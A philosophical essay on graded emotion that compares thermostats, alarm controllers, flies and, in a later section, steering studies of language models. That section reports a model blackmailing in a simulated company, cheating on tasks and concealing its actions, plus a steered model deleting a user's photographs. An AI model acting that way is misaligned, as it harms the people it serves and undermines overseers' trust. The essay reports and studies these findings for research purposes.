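For richness we need to look at the states themselves. The neuroscientists Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, propose to stop asking whether flies have fear and to ask instead whether they have internal states with the general features of emotion. They describe four such features, which they call building blocks or "emotion primitives":

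- scalability: the state can be stronger or weaker, and a stronger one may bring on different behaviour, as when an octopus relies on camouflage until a threat comes close and then squirts ink and shoots away;
- valence, which in simple animals may show up as opposite actions such as approach and withdrawal;
- persistence: the state outlasts whatever caused it, as when stress hormones stay high for many minutes after a threat;
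- generalisation: many different things can cause the state, it has many effects, and it changes how the animal responds to something else.

Anderson and Adolphs illustrate generalisation with an experiment in which researchers shook honeybees vigorously and then gave them an ambiguous smell. The shaken bees responded more pessimistically, although the smell was unrelated to the shaking. A simple reflex would have ended with the shaking and would not have changed how the bees responded to smells.

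Flies do well by these criteria. According to the Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018), a dark shadow passing overhead puts them in a fear-like state, and researchers have measured its scalability, persistence and generalisation. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports similar results from flies walking in an open arena. Longer periods of isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock changed their movements more. Most of these treatments ended before the test began, so any state they produced must have lasted into it. The paper also cites evidence that flies which repeatedly win or lose fights later behave differently when they explore objects or cross gaps.

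The table scores the four test cases on the building blocks, with 0 for absent, ½ for partly present and 1 for clearly present. Anderson and Adolphs do not give scores, and someone else might mark a few cells differently.

| | Scalability | Valence | Persistence | Generalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Rate-sensing thermostat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
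| Alarm controller | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| Fly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The simple thermostat shows a modest kind of persistence, because its heating stays on between 19 °C and 21 °C after the cold that triggered it has passed. It also responds to cold and to heat in opposite ways. But "too cold" and "too hot" are both departures from its goal, so the opposite responses do not correspond to something good and something bad. Anderson and Adolphs note a similar mismatch in human faces, where fear widens the eyes and nostrils and disgust narrows them, although both are negative emotions. The thermostat shows no scalability, because it turns the heating on in the same way at 18 °C and at 5 °C.

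The rate-sensing thermostat fully meets the criterion of scalability because its output rises and falls with the shortfall in progress, though unlike the octopus it never switches to a different kind of behaviour. It also fully meets the criterion of valence because it responds to slow and fast progress in opposite ways. It has no persistence, since an earlier delay stops affecting its output once the room warms at the expected rate. But an engineer could easily add persistence. Many industrial controllers add up past errors and include the total in their output, so a long cold spell continues to affect them after the room has warmed up. Anderson and Adolphs suggest that persistence in brains may sometimes arise in a similar way, from circuits that accumulate signals over time.

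The alarm controller does best on persistence, since its state can last 59 minutes longer than the fault. It gets only half a mark for generalisation because, although the state has several effects and changes the response to the household's unrelated timer, few things can cause it. Its valence is also partial, because the state protects the boiler from something harmful but the controller has no opposite state for things going well.

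The two more elaborate controllers therefore tie at 2. The rate-sensing thermostat scores on scalability and valence, while the alarm controller scores mostly on persistence and generalisation. Which of them has more emotion depends on how much weight we give each building block. We don't need weights to say that the fly's state is richer than any controller's, because the fly scores at least as high as every controller on every building block.

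The building blocks can also vary independently within a single animal. *Examining affective structure in chickens* notes that one punishment may have mild but long-lasting effects, while another has powerful but brief ones. The marks also don't capture all of richness, since a grieving person would also score 4. Above the level of the fly, we would need finer measures. One candidate, from *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, is how far a state is independent of the sensory details of its cause. Another is how many coordinated responses it produces. Both clearly vary across species.

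Anderson and Adolphs would not accept that a controller has an emotion just because it scores above zero. They present the building blocks as a guide to where to look, and they define emotion as a state of a central nervous system, which controllers lack. *Animal emotion* calls this definition prescriptive, meaning that it sets out how researchers will use the word rather than describing how people already use it. Other prescriptive definitions give different answers about which animals have emotions.

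They also ask for a kind of evidence that the table leaves out. If several effects come from one central state, interfering with that state should change all of them. The fruit fly's body clock passes this test because altering the clock's genes shifts many daily rhythms at once, whereas altering a single output shifts only that one. An alarm controller with a single timer would also pass, but one with three separate timers would fail, even though both have the same score in the table.

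### Valence as a rate of progress

Full marks for the rate-sensing thermostat's valence depend on a theory that the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier set out in 1990. They describe two feedback loops. One compares a person's situation with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. The other monitors how well the first is doing, by comparing how fast the difference is shrinking with a reference rate that the person finds acceptable. Carver and Scheier propose that people experience the result of this second comparison as affect:

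valence = actual rate of progress − expected rate.

The formula does not include distance from the goal, so a student who has written one chapter of a thesis in a good week may be happier than one who has been stuck on the last page for a month.

Suppose a rate-sensing thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 16 °C, and its expected warming rate is 0.3 °C a minute. If the room warms by 0.5 °C a minute, the valence is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. If an open window slows the warming to 0.1 °C a minute, the valence is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. In both cases, the room is 4 °C too cold and getting warmer.

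The expected rate can't stay at 0.3, because once the room reached 20 °C and stopped warming, the valence would be −0.3 for as long as the room stayed at that temperature. The proportional-plus-derivative design avoids this by setting the expected rate to the error divided by the constant D. If D is about 13 minutes, the expected rate is 0.3 °C a minute when the room is 4 °C too cold and falls to zero at the set point. Within the heater's limits, its power is proportional to the valence with the sign reversed, so it supplies more heat when progress is worse.

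The rate-sensing thermostat therefore meets the formula exactly, but Carver and Scheier meant the formula to explain what makes people feel good or bad. Even if human feelings follow rates of progress perfectly, that would not show that everything that computes such a rate has feelings or any other kind of affect. To conclude that, a functionalist would have to add that affect consists only of making this comparison and acting on it.

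The size of the result is also hard to interpret. If an engineer changed the expected rate from 0.3 to 0.6 °C a minute, a result of +0.2 (good news) would become −0.1 (bad news) with no change in the room. That may be acceptable, since people's moods also depend on their expectations. But there is no way to convert 0.2 °C a minute into an amount of human annoyance. We can say that this thermostat's state is twice as negative at −0.2 as at −0.1, but not whether either is a little or a lot compared with a person's.

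### Valence as falling free energy

A later theory drops the expected rate of progress and starts from a different quantity. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which an agent's free energy falls. "Free energy" here comes from information theory and has nothing to do with fuel. The idea is that an agent has a model of the world, which makes some sensations more probable than others. The less probable a sensation is according to the model, the more surprising it is. Free energy, *F*, adds to this surprise a penalty for how far the agent's current beliefs are from the best beliefs it could form with that model:

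*F* = penalty − ln *p*(sensation | model).

The second part is the surprise. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than the surprise. According to the free-energy principle, living things keep *F* low either by improving their beliefs or by acting to bring about the sensations they expect, which makes a goal a kind of expectation.

On this account, valence is −d*F*/d*t*, where *F* is free energy. It is positive while *F* falls, negative while *F* rises and zero while *F* is constant, however high *F* is. *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* presents this as a generalisation of the older idea about progress towards goals, since desired states are only one kind of state an agent can expect.

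The two theories can disagree about a thermostat. Suppose, to keep the mathematics simple, that we credit it with a model on which temperatures follow a bell curve around 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that the penalty is zero. If the room is *e* degrees too cold, then *F* = *e*²/2 plus a constant. If the room is warming at a rate *r*, the valence works out as *e* × *r*. At 16 °C, where *e* is 4, the results are:

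| Change in the room, °C a minute | Carver and Scheier, expecting 0.3 | Joffily and Coricelli |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 0.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Warming by 0.3 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Warming by 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Cooling by 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The columns use different units, so only the signs are comparable. With the window open and the room warming by 0.1 °C a minute, the thermostat's state is negative on one theory and positive on the other.

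Adding expectations about the rate of change could bring the free-energy account closer to Carver and Scheier's theory. In *How mood tunes prediction*, a person's overall sense of how things are going depends on how they expect free energy (*F*) to change over time. A thermostat that expected *F* to fall quickly would then be doing badly when *F* fell slowly, as it would in Carver and Scheier's theory.

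Joffily and Coricelli also distinguish emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. An agent is hopeful when free energy falls faster and faster, and happy when the fall slows. It is afraid when free energy rises faster and faster, and unhappy when the rise slows. Relief comes when free energy stops rising and starts to fall, and disappointment when the reverse happens. On a cold morning, a thermostat would be relieved when the radiators first began to warm the room, hopeful as the warming sped up, and happy as the room approached 20 °C.

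Joffily and Coricelli hold that an agent need not represent its valence, which arises from the process of reducing free energy. Even without the rate-sensing mechanism, a simple thermostat would therefore have the same sequence of emotions in the same room, if it really had the model we credited to it. That condition is doubtful, because the thermostat's three-part rule does not specify a bell curve or a standard deviation of 1 °C. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, every valence would be a quarter of the size. Joffily and Coricelli accept that we can test their theory only after fixing a particular model, and for the thermostat an observer chooses that model.

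Their proposal is more convincing for agents that learn, because valence can affect how quickly they learn. They simulated an agent that had to estimate how often a slot machine paid out over 320 plays. The chance of winning was 50% for 100 plays, then alternated between 90% and 10% every 20 plays, and then returned to 50%. An agent that ignored valence settled on an estimate of 50% and did not adjust it when the odds changed. When negative valence made the agent less certain of its estimate, and so quicker to learn from the latest results, it followed the changes closely. It did about as well as a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the odds were. A thermostat does not learn, so even if its free energy falls and rises, the rate does not affect what it does next.

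### Why a graded property need not reach the thermostat

A property can come in degrees and still be completely absent from some things. Fluency in Japanese ranges from a few phrases to complete mastery, and most people have none. Similarly, people can accept that emotion is graded without having to grant a very simple system like a thermostat even a small amount of it.

A graded property can also begin well above the bottom of the scale that underlies it. Hurricanes fall into five categories by wind speed, which varies smoothly down to zero. But the lowest category starts at 74 miles an hour, so a breeze is not a weak hurricane. Emotion might be similar, with persistence, scalability and the other features varying smoothly from thermostats to people, and emotion beginning only where enough of them occur together.

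The comparison between a thermostat's emotion and a grain of sand's weight assumes that emotion has no threshold below which it is absent. A grain must weigh something because enough grains together weigh as much as a boulder. But nobody thinks that ten thousand thermostats together contain as much distress as one frightened dog, or that the dog's fear consists of thermostat-sized pieces. A defender of minimal emotion can still hold that thermostats have some emotion, but needs a reason other than the analogy with weight.

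A system's degree of emotion depends on how we combine its scores on the four building blocks. If we average the scores, the simple thermostat gets ¼, the rate-sensing thermostat and the alarm controller get ½ each, and the fly gets 1. If we multiply them, the fly still gets 1, but all three controllers get 0 because each lacks at least one building block. Both rules make emotion graded, since either allows any value between 0 and 1, so the fact that emotion comes in degrees gives us no reason to prefer the average to the product.

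Anderson and Adolphs offer some support for a rule more like the product. They think the building blocks may have evolved separately for various purposes, and that brains combine them in a specific way to produce emotions. Some may serve non-emotional processes on their own. If so, a device with only one or two of them has ingredients of emotion rather than a small emotion.

But multiplying the scores would exclude only these particular controllers. An engineer could combine the rate-sensing thermostat with the alarm controller, make the alarm last longer after a more serious fault, and let a gas leak or a blocked pipe also set it off. The combined device would score above zero on all four building blocks and still be quite simple. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to set a higher threshold or add another requirement, such as a nervous system.

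Zero means different things on different scales. An object at 0 °C still has plenty of heat. In Carver and Scheier's formula, zero means that progress is exactly as fast as expected. A contented person can be at zero for an hour without losing the capacity for emotion, and a rate-sensing thermostat can be at zero too. The simple thermostat doesn't compare rates, so it has no position on this scale, much as a person who never sat an exam has no mark rather than a mark of 0.

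### Small steps and sharp lines

Another argument from degrees of emotion to emotion in thermostats relies on small steps. Philosophers call it the sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so if you keep removing grains, the last grain must still be a heap.

The alarm controller allows an exact version. Suppose someone accepts that it is alarmed when its special state lasts an hour after the fault clears. Now build a series of controllers, each of which stays in that state for one second less than the one before:

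1. A controller that stays in the state for 3,600 seconds is alarmed.
2. If a controller that stays in the state for *n* seconds is alarmed, so is one that stays in it for *n* − 1 seconds.
3. So a controller that returns to normal the moment the fault clears is alarmed.

Each step seems too small to matter, but 3,600 of them lead to a device with no persistence. A similar series could start with a frightened person and remove one small ability at a time until only a thermostat was left. Dennett's enriched thermostat is such a series for belief, except that it starts with the thermostat and adds abilities.

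The same reasoning also works in reverse. Suppose that a controller that returns to normal at once is not alarmed, and that one extra second can never make the difference. Then a controller that stays in the state for an hour is not alarmed either. If we start from the thermostat and add one small ability at a time, we can "prove" in the same way that no human being has ever been afraid. Since people are sometimes afraid, this pattern of argument can lead from true premises to false conclusions, so we can't use it to show either that everything has emotion or that nothing does.

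Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some think there is a sharp line that nobody can locate, so premise 2 is false for one particular *n*. Others think no fact settles the middle cases, and premise 2 is not true as a general rule even though we can't name the step at which it fails. A third group thinks truth comes in degrees. On that view, "this controller is alarmed" might be fully true at 3,600 seconds, half true at 1,800 and completely false at 0. Each step then falls short of full truth by only 1/3,600, which is why it seems true, but 3,600 such shortfalls add up to 1.

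It can be half true that a system has an emotion without the emotion being any less intense. In the controller that stays alarmed for 1,800 seconds, the gas valve is fully shut and the timer has no effect, just as in the original, so if its alarm is a borderline case of emotion, that is not because the alarm is faint.

None of the three responses changes what we should think about either end of the series. The small steps between a thermostat and a person don't undermine a good reason to think that the thermostat has no emotion, and we don't need them if we already have good reason to think that it has some. As with consciousness, the borderline cases may all lie well above the simple thermostat in the series.

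An emotion can be reduced step by step in many ways. We could shorten the controller's alarm from an hour to nothing while keeping its four effects, or keep the full hour and remove the effects one by one until only the closed valve was left. People might stop calling the controller "alarmed" after 3,000 steps in the first series, while in the second they might stop as soon as it started responding to the timer again.

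## Whether a graded concept of emotion still explains anything

Anyone who applies emotion words to very simple systems has to show that the words still help to explain what those systems do. If calling a controller "alarmed" explained nothing, it would hardly matter how short an alarm could get before people stopped using the word.

### The dilution objection

The dilution objection holds that if the word "emotion" is applied too liberally, it stops explaining anything. When a dog bolts from the room and its owner says it was afraid, a visitor learns that the dog did not smell food in the kitchen and will probably be hard to coax back. But if every state that steers a system towards a goal counted as an emotion, "it did that because it was afraid" would tell the visitor no more than "it did that because of its control state", which is true of anything that controls itself.

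Sloman complained that "intelligence requires emotion" is a truism if emotions include all goals and preferences. If they include only states in which one part of a system disrupts another, he thinks the claim is false, because such states can interfere with sensible decisions. In 1981 he and Monica Croucher had argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that make emotional states possible. The states themselves could be a by-product of those mechanisms, like thrashing in a computer, but many readers took Sloman and Croucher to mean that the robot would need them.

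The claim that thermostats have emotions can be read in the same two ways. It is uninformative on the broad reading and false of simple thermostats on the narrow one, because they have no other processes to disrupt.

Naming a particular emotion explains less than one might hope. Sloman suggests that fear, defined without reference to any architecture, might be any state in which a system registers that it must escape or prevent some possible harm. A frost thermostat that keeps pipes from freezing arguably fits this definition. But Sloman expects the state to show itself very differently in insects, rabbits and humans, so we can infer from the definition only that the system will act against the harm.

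Temperature explains why ice melts even though every object has a temperature, so a defender of graded emotion can reply that a property can explain things even if everything has it. But a given temperature supports the same predictions everywhere, and nobody has a comparable law for emotion. If a spoon and a bowl of soup are both at 60 °C, no heat will flow between them, whatever they are made of. If we gave a thermostat and a dog the same low score for fear, we couldn't use that score to predict anything both would do.

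### The carry-over test

Suppose a horse shies at a plastic bag in a hedge. A rider who knows that the horse is frightened rather than stubborn expects it to stare at the hedge, jump at the next small noise and resist going down the same lane tomorrow. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, list similar changes in frightened people. Their attention narrows towards the threat, they make decisions about it faster, and their memory is biased towards it. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the emotion rather than consequences of it, and add that an emotion lasts longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood.

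Describing the horse as afraid explains its behaviour by linking many possible causes (a bag, a gunshot, a strange dog) to many effects through one state. Someone who sees one effect can then predict others.

This suggests a rule for simple systems, which we can call the carry-over test. An emotion word is useful to the extent that the inferences it supports in clear cases also hold for the system. To test "fear", for example, we list what we would infer about a frightened horse or person and check how much of it is true of the system. We exclude whatever led us to use the word, because we already knew it.

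Suppose we call the alarm controller frightened because a danger made it stop what it was doing. The table lists seven other things we would expect of a frightened animal. It also includes a more elaborate controller. This controller's alarm lasts longer if another fault occurred that week, and for a month it avoids the burner setting at which the flame failed.

| Expected after a fright | Alarm controller | Learning controller |
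|---|---|---|
| Stays wary after the danger has passed | Yes | Yes |
| Watches its surroundings more closely | Yes | Yes |
| Neglects its routine | Yes | Yes |
| Reacts more to a second fright soon afterwards | No | Yes |
| Later avoids the circumstances of the fright | No | Yes |
| Reacts more to a greater danger | No | No |
| Calms down sooner if something signals safety | No | No |

Three of the seven inferences carry over to the alarm controller and five to the learning controller. The exact numbers mean little, because we could split one inference into two or add others. But every inference that holds for the alarm controller also holds for the learning controller, so "frightened" explains more about the learning controller however we count.

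The concept of emotion explains much less about the simple thermostat. If we call it distressed because it acts to end the cold, we would expect it to try something else when its usual remedy fails, as a cold dog that loses its blanket looks for another warm place. But a thermostat whose boiler has broken keeps signalling for heat. It has no other activities for distress to disrupt, and it never learns to act before the cold arrives. The closest thing to a successful inference is that its heating stays on for a while after the room has risen above 19 °C.

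The natural word for the rate-sensing thermostat is "frustrated", because it increases its output when progress is slower than expected. A frustrated person who still gets nowhere usually changes method, gives up or becomes irritable with other people, whereas the thermostat only raises its output to the maximum and keeps it there.

The fly passes more of the test than either thermostat does. A passing shadow puts it in a state that persists, varies in strength and affects its other behaviour. Flies can also learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. Researchers who started from the word "fear" could have predicted these results before doing the experiments, which is better evidence for the word than any resemblance noticed afterwards.

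The test measures how much an emotion word explains about a system, not how intense the system's state is or whether the system feels anything. For example, a mild fright supports many of the same inferences as a severe one.

### Would "alarm mode" do as well?

The relabelling objection is that "frightened" adds nothing to "in alarm mode", and for the alarm controller it succeeds. Anyone who has read a few lines of the manual knows exactly what the controller does in alarm mode. "Frightened" conveys some of this less precisely, and it also suggests four things in the table that are false of the controller. The plainer label is better because it doesn't lead to these false predictions.

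The objection is weaker for the learning controller. A householder who hears that the heating "gets nervous after a fault" will correctly expect it to be more sensitive for a few days and to avoid whatever it was doing when the flame went out. "Alarm mode" would convey this only if someone also explained the rules about repeated faults and burner settings. "Nervous" is a useful summary because people already know how nervous animals behave, though it misleads them about how the controller responds to reassurance.

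We have no manual that explains how a horse works. If we called a frightened horse's state "mode F" and wrote down everything people have learned about it, including the staring, the jumpiness and the reluctance to go back down the lane, most of what we wrote would come from our knowledge of other frightened animals. We would use "mode F" exactly as we now use "fear", so the new label wouldn't change what we could explain.

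The relabelling and dilution objections therefore both lose force gradually as more inferences carry over from one case to another. "Fear" can apply to horses, people and perhaps flies without being diluted, provided that what we learn about one of them helps us predict the others. Applying it to float valves would dilute the concept, because nothing we know about horses helps us predict what a float valve will do.

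One emotion word may also fit a system when others don't. We might have reason to call the learning controller nervous, but none to call it angry, proud or even happy. Assigning it a single overall degree of emotion would hide this difference.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

The carry-over test depends on checking inferences, a step that is easy to skip when behaviour looks emotional. In *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines that show how little it takes to produce such behaviour. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, describes them as thought experiments about how simple control systems interact with well-placed sensors and motors.

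A small cart has a light sensor at each front corner and a separate motor for the wheel on each side. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on its own side or the opposite side, and the signal either speeds the motor up or slows it down.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the right, so that the right sensor reads 6 and the left sensor reads 4. If the wires speed the motors up, let each wheel's speed equal the reading it receives. If they slow the motors down, let the speed be 10 minus the reading. These numbers are only for illustration. A cart turns away from its faster wheel, so there are four results:

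| Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | Closer to the lamp | It looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, speed up | 4 | 6 | Away from the lamp | Faster | Fear |
| Crossed, speed up | 6 | 4 | Towards the lamp | Faster | Aggression |
| Same side, slow down | 6 | 4 | Towards the lamp | Slower | Love |
| Crossed, slow down | 4 | 6 | Away from the lamp | Slower | Love that strays |

The first cart turns away from the lamp and slows to a stop in the dark as the light on its sensors fades. When the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp, speeds up as the light gets brighter and crashes into it. If the wires run straight and slow the motors, the cart approaches the lamp ever more slowly and stops in front of it. The last cart lingers near the lamp and then wanders off, perhaps towards another one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a review of the book, describes this behaviour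 as affection with "a wandering eye".

The first cart has only two wires, but someone who saw only its path might suppose that it can recognise lamps, dislikes them and has chosen an escape route. The path depends on the room as well as the cart. A second lamp, a bump in the floor or a shiny wall will produce detours and apparent hesitations, and an observer who explains each of them by a separate event inside the cart will overestimate the complexity of its mechanism.

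Many mechanisms can produce the same path, and people tend to think first of the one that would make a person move that way. Braitenberg summed up the difficulty as the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page by a programmer who built a simulator of Braitenberg's machines, the law means that guessing a structure from behaviour is much harder than inventing one that produces the behaviour.

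The word "fear" is a poor guide to how the first cart behaves. The cart does flee faster from a brighter lamp, as the word suggests. But it stops as soon as someone switches the lamp off, and it never learns to keep out of the lamp's corner. If the lamp is directly ahead, both sensors give the same reading, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the cart drives straight into the lamp.

Braitenberg's law does not show that real fear must be complicated. Shalizi draws almost the opposite lesson, that the mechanisms in animals may be less complicated than they look from outside. If a fly's fear depended on a fairly small circuit, the inferences that already hold for flies would still hold. The word "fear" does not apply to the first cart because so few inferences hold for it, and so few hold because it has only two wires.

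### Seeing fear in a circle

People easily find emotion in moving objects. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed students a 90-second film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a part that opens and closes like a door. They asked the first group of 34 students to write down what happened. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, most wrote about animate characters, usually people and in two cases birds.

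Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the shapes as people, then asked what the shapes were like. According to the *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a University of California, San Diego page that compares the 1944 answers with those of a recent class, 97% gave answers such as aggressive, mean or a bully for the large triangle, and 75% gave answers such as frightened, timid or meek for the circle. They agreed less about the small triangle, which 47% called brave or defiant and 36% called sly or clever.

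The circle moved as it did because the film-makers had moved it, one frame at a time, not because it was frightened. The students saw fear in it easily, and most of them agreed, but neither fact was a sign that any fear was there.

Such impressions are weak evidence of fear, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that people call a frightened animal frightened 95% of the time, and call something without fear that moves like the circle frightened 75% of the time. The impression is then only 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27, times as likely when the fear is real. Someone who initially thought fear was 50% likely should raise that to about 56%.

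The 95% is an assumption, and the 75% comes from people who were told to see the shapes as persons and watched a film designed to tell a story. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many later researchers have used the same film. Most moving objects would produce the impression less often, which would make it better evidence when it did occur. But a designer can easily produce it on purpose. If the alarm controller shuddered and whimpered when it closed the gas valve, more householders would think it was frightened, even though no more of the inferences in the table would hold.

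### Functional emotions in language models

A 2026 dispute about language models, which are far more complex than a heating controller, also depends largely on which inferences carry over. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported internal representations of 171 emotion concepts. They call what they found "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

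Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes their method. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with twelve stories for each of the 171 emotions on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in all. Their instructions forbade it to name the emotion. They then recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while it processes a text. To find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to desperation, for example, they calculated

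desperation vector = average for desperate stories − average for the other stories,

and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues. By adding a vector to the activations, or subtracting it, they could then strengthen or weaken the representation while the model was working. Researchers call this steering.

In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. According to Goldenberg and Gross, the figure rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse. So one inference we make about desperate people, that they go to extremes, seems to carry over to the model.

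Goldenberg and Gross reply that this is not enough. They think emotions have two main functions, to interpret situations and to reorganise how the whole system responds to them. They grant that Claude partly performs the first function. But they argue that it does not perform the second, because its representations change which words it produces, as any other feature of the context does, but do not narrow attention, speed up decisions or produce a lasting change in motivation. They do not object that the model lacks a body or conscious feelings. They accept that a threatened crowd, which has no single body, can have a collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

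Their argument from the fixed structure of each pass through the network seems too quick. A fright doesn't rewire a person's brain either. It changes how signals flow through the brain, and the flow of information through a language model also depends on its activations. Experiments would have to settle whether an emotion vector reorganises that flow or only shifts the output.

Experiments on other models have had mixed results. One, in Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), tested for later avoidance. The researchers had models describe two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the models reprocess the finished text, steering them towards a good or bad state only during the passages about one of the places. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked which place the model would choose. In five of seven models, positive steering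 shifted the choice towards the steered place and negative steering shifted it away. The visible text was identical in every condition, so the effect must have come from stored traces of the earlier processing.

This resembles an animal avoiding a place where something bad happened to it, except that steering had about the same effect on the model's own choice when the text described a visit by someone called Maya. Models also predicted that a third person, who had been to neither place, would share the preference. The state seems to have become information about the place that anyone could use. When a horse is afraid of a lane, we infer that it will avoid the lane because of what happened to *it*, and that part of the inference does not apply to the models.

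*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether fear makes a model more cautious when it judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Without steering, the model recognised only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings. It recognised 28 when steered with a "fear" direction taken from emotional scenes that contained no damaged buildings. Happiness directions and random directions had no significant effect. But the reported statistics imply that the fear-steered model also called about 10 of the 28 safe buildings unsafe, up from none, and became somewhat worse at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones. The steering therefore reproduced the caution that fear causes in people, but not the sharper attention to real threats.

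People in a bad state can usually say so. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can report pain, which is not an emotion but raises the same question. One model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials when Ferrara steered it with a pain direction, and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. When Ferrara steered it during neutral tasks and then asked what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials. Smaller models learned to report the state correctly with some training, so the information was available to them. The pain direction affected what the model did, but the usual link between being in pain and saying so was missing.

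These studies used different models from Anthropic's and found their directions in different ways, so they do not settle whether Claude's desperation reorganises its processing. But they show that researchers can test the inferences one at a time, and that only some of them hold.

### Desperate, or short of options?

The relabelling objection also applies here. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track kinds of situation rather than emotions, such as having few options left or being under observation. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick them up. "Desperate" would then be a loose name for "running out of options", much as "frightened" is a loose name for the controller's alarm mode.

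Peiris cites a result from Sofroniew and colleagues in which strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more on its tasks, but its writing stayed composed. Weakening "calm" also made it cheat more, and its writing became visibly agitated. Inferring visible agitation from desperation would have failed in the first case, but this failure is less serious because some desperate people are outwardly calm.

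Another of Peiris's examples is even weaker. The "satisfied" vector of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this anomalous if the vector is read as an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But a student who finishes an incorrect proof also feels satisfied until they learn of the mistake.

The two descriptions are also less opposed than Peiris suggests. Goldenberg and Gross count interpreting a situation as one of the functions of emotion, and part of being desperate is seeing oneself as nearly out of options. The emotional label adds something only if it helps predict things that the situational label does not. Peiris proposes testing this by looking at the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. If they stay flat while other representations, such as those for concealment,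 are active, emotion words miss what matters in those episodes.

Being able to read an emotion off a model's activations is weak evidence that the model has that emotion, for much the same reason that easily seeing fear in a circle is weak evidence that the circle is afraid. Barenholtz repeated the story method using fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together, instead of a language model. On new topics, this method picked the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. A list of word associations has no emotions, so success at this task cannot show that something has them. Barenholtz accepts that the comparison does not address the steering results.

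A language model also learns from human writing, so some inferences may carry over because it imitates people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats the emotion vectors as evidence of what models have imitated. Inferences can pass the carry-over test because of imitation, since the test only checks whether predictions are correct. But if imitation is the whole explanation, we should trust the inferences less in situations that human writing does not cover.

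### Emotion without character

In *Functional Emotion Without Character* (September 2026), Zare takes a position between these views, granting current language models "a limited but genuine form" of functional emotional organisation. The steering results show that the representations have effects, but they do not yet show the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotion. Goldenberg and Gross make a similar complaint.

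Zare denies that such models have emotional character, meaning stable dispositions to feel and act in certain ways. Character would also require internal conditions that matter to the system's own continued working, a past that keeps shaping its responses, and a model of itself that connects that past to lasting values. A language model can express gratitude when the conversation calls for it. When a friend expresses gratitude, we also infer that she will remember the favour and feel some obligation next year. We generally can't infer this about the model, and storing a record of the favour would not be enough unless the record changed how the model evaluated things later.

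Zare arranges systems in three levels. Language models are at the first level because they have emotion concepts that affect what they do. Systems at the second level also regulate conditions they depend on to function, and Zare places some simple robots there. The third level is for systems with character.

The alarm controller does not fit this order. It has no concept of fear, so it fails the requirement for the first level, but it meets a crude form of Zare's requirement for the second, because it monitors a flame whose failure could destroy the boiler and changes its behaviour when the flame goes out. If we call the controller frightened, we can correctly infer that something threatens the system itself, but nothing about how it would describe a frightened person. If we call Claude frightened, we can infer something about how it would describe a frightened person, but little about whether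 anything threatens Claude itself.

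## Whether minimal emotions would matter morally

If a thermostat in a cold room is distressed, we seem to have a reason to help it, just as we have a reason to help a distressed dog. The blogger jackmastermind, in *Complexity is a cop-out*, asks whether leaving the windows open in winter is wrong because it goes against the thermostat's preference.

Anyone who calls a thermostat distressed and stands by that description must either accept that we owe it something, which seems absurd, or concede that "distress" here lacks the moral force it has when we apply the word to a dog.

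The dilemma depends on the unstated premise that whatever counts as distress must matter morally. In people and dogs, distress usually feels bad, frustrates something they want, and can spoil their lives long afterwards. Perhaps one of these features gives us the reason to help, and the word "distress" is only a sign that the feature is probably present. Similarly, a gardener can say that a tree has a wound without thinking that the tree is in pain.

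Someone who holds that a thermostat is distressed can therefore deny that we owe it anything, but has to say which feature matters morally and why the thermostat lacks it. The drawback is that we could no longer always infer "it needs help" from "it is distressed", which is one of the most useful inferences we make about distress.

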